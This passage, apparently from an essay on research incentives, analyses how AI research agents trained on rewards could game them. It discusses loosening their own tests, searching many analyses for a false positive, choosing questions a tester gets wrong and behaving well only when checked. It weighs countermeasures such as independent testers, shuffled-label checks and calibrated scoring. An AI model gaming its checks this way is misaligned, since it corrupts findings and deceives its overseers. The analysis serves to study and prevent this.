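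They tested this on two questions where the true effect was zero. One was how many of 100 peer reviews from 2020 an AI had written. The other was whether people ate fewer calories on the second of two ordinary days, judged from 100 pairs of food diaries. They ran 11 combinations of instructions and settings on 20 models, and counted a combination as a successful hack if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or put the second day lower in at least 53% of pairs. On the next model, 17 of the 23 review hacks and 32 of the 44 diary hacks failed. They also preregistered their own study in March 2026, six days before Grok 4.20 came out. Six of the seven combinations that had hacked the previous model failed on Grok 4.20.

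These rates are encouraging, but the threshold for a hack was low. A model that guessed at random would reach 53% on 100 diary pairs about 31% of the time. In the published results, 44 of the 184 usable diary runs (24%) reached it. If a hack's success on one model were unrelated to its success on the next, 76% of hacks would fail to carry over, and 73% did. Most of the diary hacks were therefore probably luck, which any repetition would expose. Only two runs reached 59%, the level at which a conventional one-sided test would give a significant result. The study is weaker evidence about a determined researcher who finds a strong hack, although at least 60% of hacks still failed when the researchers imitated someone choosing the most promising combination.

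The protocol has little downside. Genuine effects showed up about as often on the next model as on a repeat run of the same one, and the median wait for a new model was ten days. But the registry must prevent researchers from privately preregistering many procedures and publishing only the one that worked. Existing registries block near-duplicate entries or make entries public after a delay. An AI agent could file thousands of entries, so the registry would have to count them all.

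Waiting ten days for each result would be far too slow for training, which needs thousands of rewards. A developer could get the same protection by withholding part of the data until the agent has committed to an analysis.

### Paying for null results

The simplest change is to reward negative results as well as positive ones. As with journals in the 2016 model, this shrinks the advantage of careless methods, but removes it only if both kinds of result earn the same reward.

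But rewarding all null results equally also rewards studies that had little chance of finding anything. Suppose a hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true. A null result from a study with a power of 0.8 lowers that chance to 17%, while one from a study with a power of 0.1 lowers it only to 49%. The weak study takes fewer resources and would get the same reward. For this reason, rewards for negative results made samples smaller in simulations by Tiokhin and colleagues.

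The reward should therefore depend on what the study could have detected, and someone other than the agent has to work that out before the result is known. They also need to check that the experiment worked, since a broken one reliably finds nothing. For example, they could plant a known effect in the data without telling the agent and withhold the reward if the agent misses it. An agent could still earn rewards by carefully testing absurd hypotheses. To prevent that, reviewers could approve the question and the plan in advance, as journals do with registered reports. But they would then be judging how promising the idea looks, and in Yang and Shi's experiment, optimising for an AI judge's ratings made hypotheses less likely to be true.

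### Separating the tester from the reward

An agent that runs its own tests can raise its reward by loosening them, so a developer could have a separate tester decide whether a result counts. If only results that held up on data the agent had never seen earned a reward, searching through analyses would produce no more false positives than an honest test. Gunsilius and colleagues found this when they reran GPT-6-Luna's analyses on fresh data. But the tester must count attempts, because an agent that can submit many analyses of the same false hypothesis will eventually get one through by luck.

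A tester that runs as a separate program but shares the agent's weights is not independent. It will tend to make the same errors, and rewarding the agent may change both. The Agentic Bootstrap, which compares a result with thousands of other defensible analyses, could serve as a tester only if the models that produce those analyses are kept out of the agent's training. If an organisation pays its testers for the number of findings they confirm, they are in the same position as the labs in the 2016 model. Testers would need to be paid the same whatever the result, and audited occasionally to make sure that they do the work.

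Even with separation, the agent can learn to choose questions that the tester usually gets wrong. In the example of cigarette lighters and lung cancer, fresh data would contain the same confounder. Separation also removes what protects careful labs in Stewart and Plotkin's model, where the effort that finds better hypotheses also makes testing more careful. An independent tester gains nothing from better hypotheses, so it needs another reason to be careful.

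### A pass mark instead of a ranking

Like the modified lottery, a reward could treat all studies above a minimum standard equally instead of ranking them. In the 2016 model, competition between labs never stops, because one lab always has the most papers. Many training methods also compare responses within a group, but no response becomes more likely if all of them earn the same reward. Fisher-R1's training discards such groups. With a pass mark, the selection pressure would therefore fade once all the agent's studies met the standard.

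Developers who still want positive results could reward them only if the agent passes a check on its methods. Suppose a checker gives the agent 50 datasets with shuffled labels, and the agent passes if it reports a positive result in five or fewer. The table assumes a power of 0.8 and a base rate of 0.1.

| Agent's false-positive rate | Chance of passing | Chance of a positive result in the real study | Expected reward |
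|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96% | 0.125 | 0.120 |
| 7% | 86% | 0.143 | 0.124 |
| 10% | 62% | 0.170 | 0.105 |
| 20% | 5% | 0.260 | 0.012 |

Without the check, an agent with a false-positive rate of 20% would earn twice as much as one with a rate of 5%. With it, the agent earns the most at a rate of about 6 or 7%. The agent drifts a little towards the limit, as labs would in the modified lottery, but gains nothing by going further.

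The check is expensive because it has to cover the agent's whole routine, including its choice of what to report. At the $1.68 per run that Miao, Pritchard and Zou paid for their agents, a check of 50 reruns costs $84. Tong and colleagues used a training run of 32,000 attempts. Checking every attempt in a run that size would cost $2.7 million, compared with about $54,000 for the attempts. The agent might also learn to recognise a check and behave well only then. The checker can make this harder by shuffling only the variable in question and leaving the other relationships intact.

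### Penalties for results that fail later

Checking a random 2% of attempts, about the audit rate that worked for Barnett and colleagues, would cost another $54,000. Because so few attempts are checked, the penalty must be large. The earlier agent that tries 20 analyses and reports any success gains about 0.56 points per study over a careful one, so a penalty of 100 points would outweigh this gain if the developer caught about one attempt in 180.

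But this calculation assumes that the model receives the full penalty, as did the earlier estimate that a ten-point penalty would work if labs retested 4.6% of positive results. In practice, Tong and colleagues, Kale and colleagues, and Miao, Mu and colleagues all divide the rewards in each group of responses by their standard deviation. In a group of eight, no response can then score more than about 2.6 standard deviations below the average, whether its penalty is 100 points or 10,000. If one response uses a search through 20 analyses and the other seven use careful methods, that response scores about 1.3 standard deviations above the average when nobody checks it. The developer would then have to catch about a third of such responses to remove the advantage of searching. Occasional heavy penalties therefore work only if the developer stops rescaling the rewards or applies the penalty after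 rescaling.

An agent can avoid penalties for failed replications by making claims that are vague or too expensive to retest. Someone else must therefore choose which claims to retest, and untestable claims should earn no reward. Penalties also punish honest work, because even a careful lab's findings often fail to replicate.

One way to protect honest agents is to penalise overconfidence instead of failure. The agent states the probability (q) that its finding will survive a retest, and earns 1 − (q − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the finding survives and 0 if it doesn't. By the 2016 formulas, a careful lab's finding has a 53% chance of surviving. An agent that says so earns 0.75 on average, while one that claims 95% earns 0.57. Stating the true probability earns the most on average, so the agent has no reason to exaggerate. The reward still favours obvious findings, though, because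 a claim that is certainly true has an 80% chance of surviving the same retest, and an agent that says so earns 0.84 on average. A developer could correct for this by rewarding only the improvement over an independent forecast made before the study, which would require a forecaster whom the reward doesn't affect.
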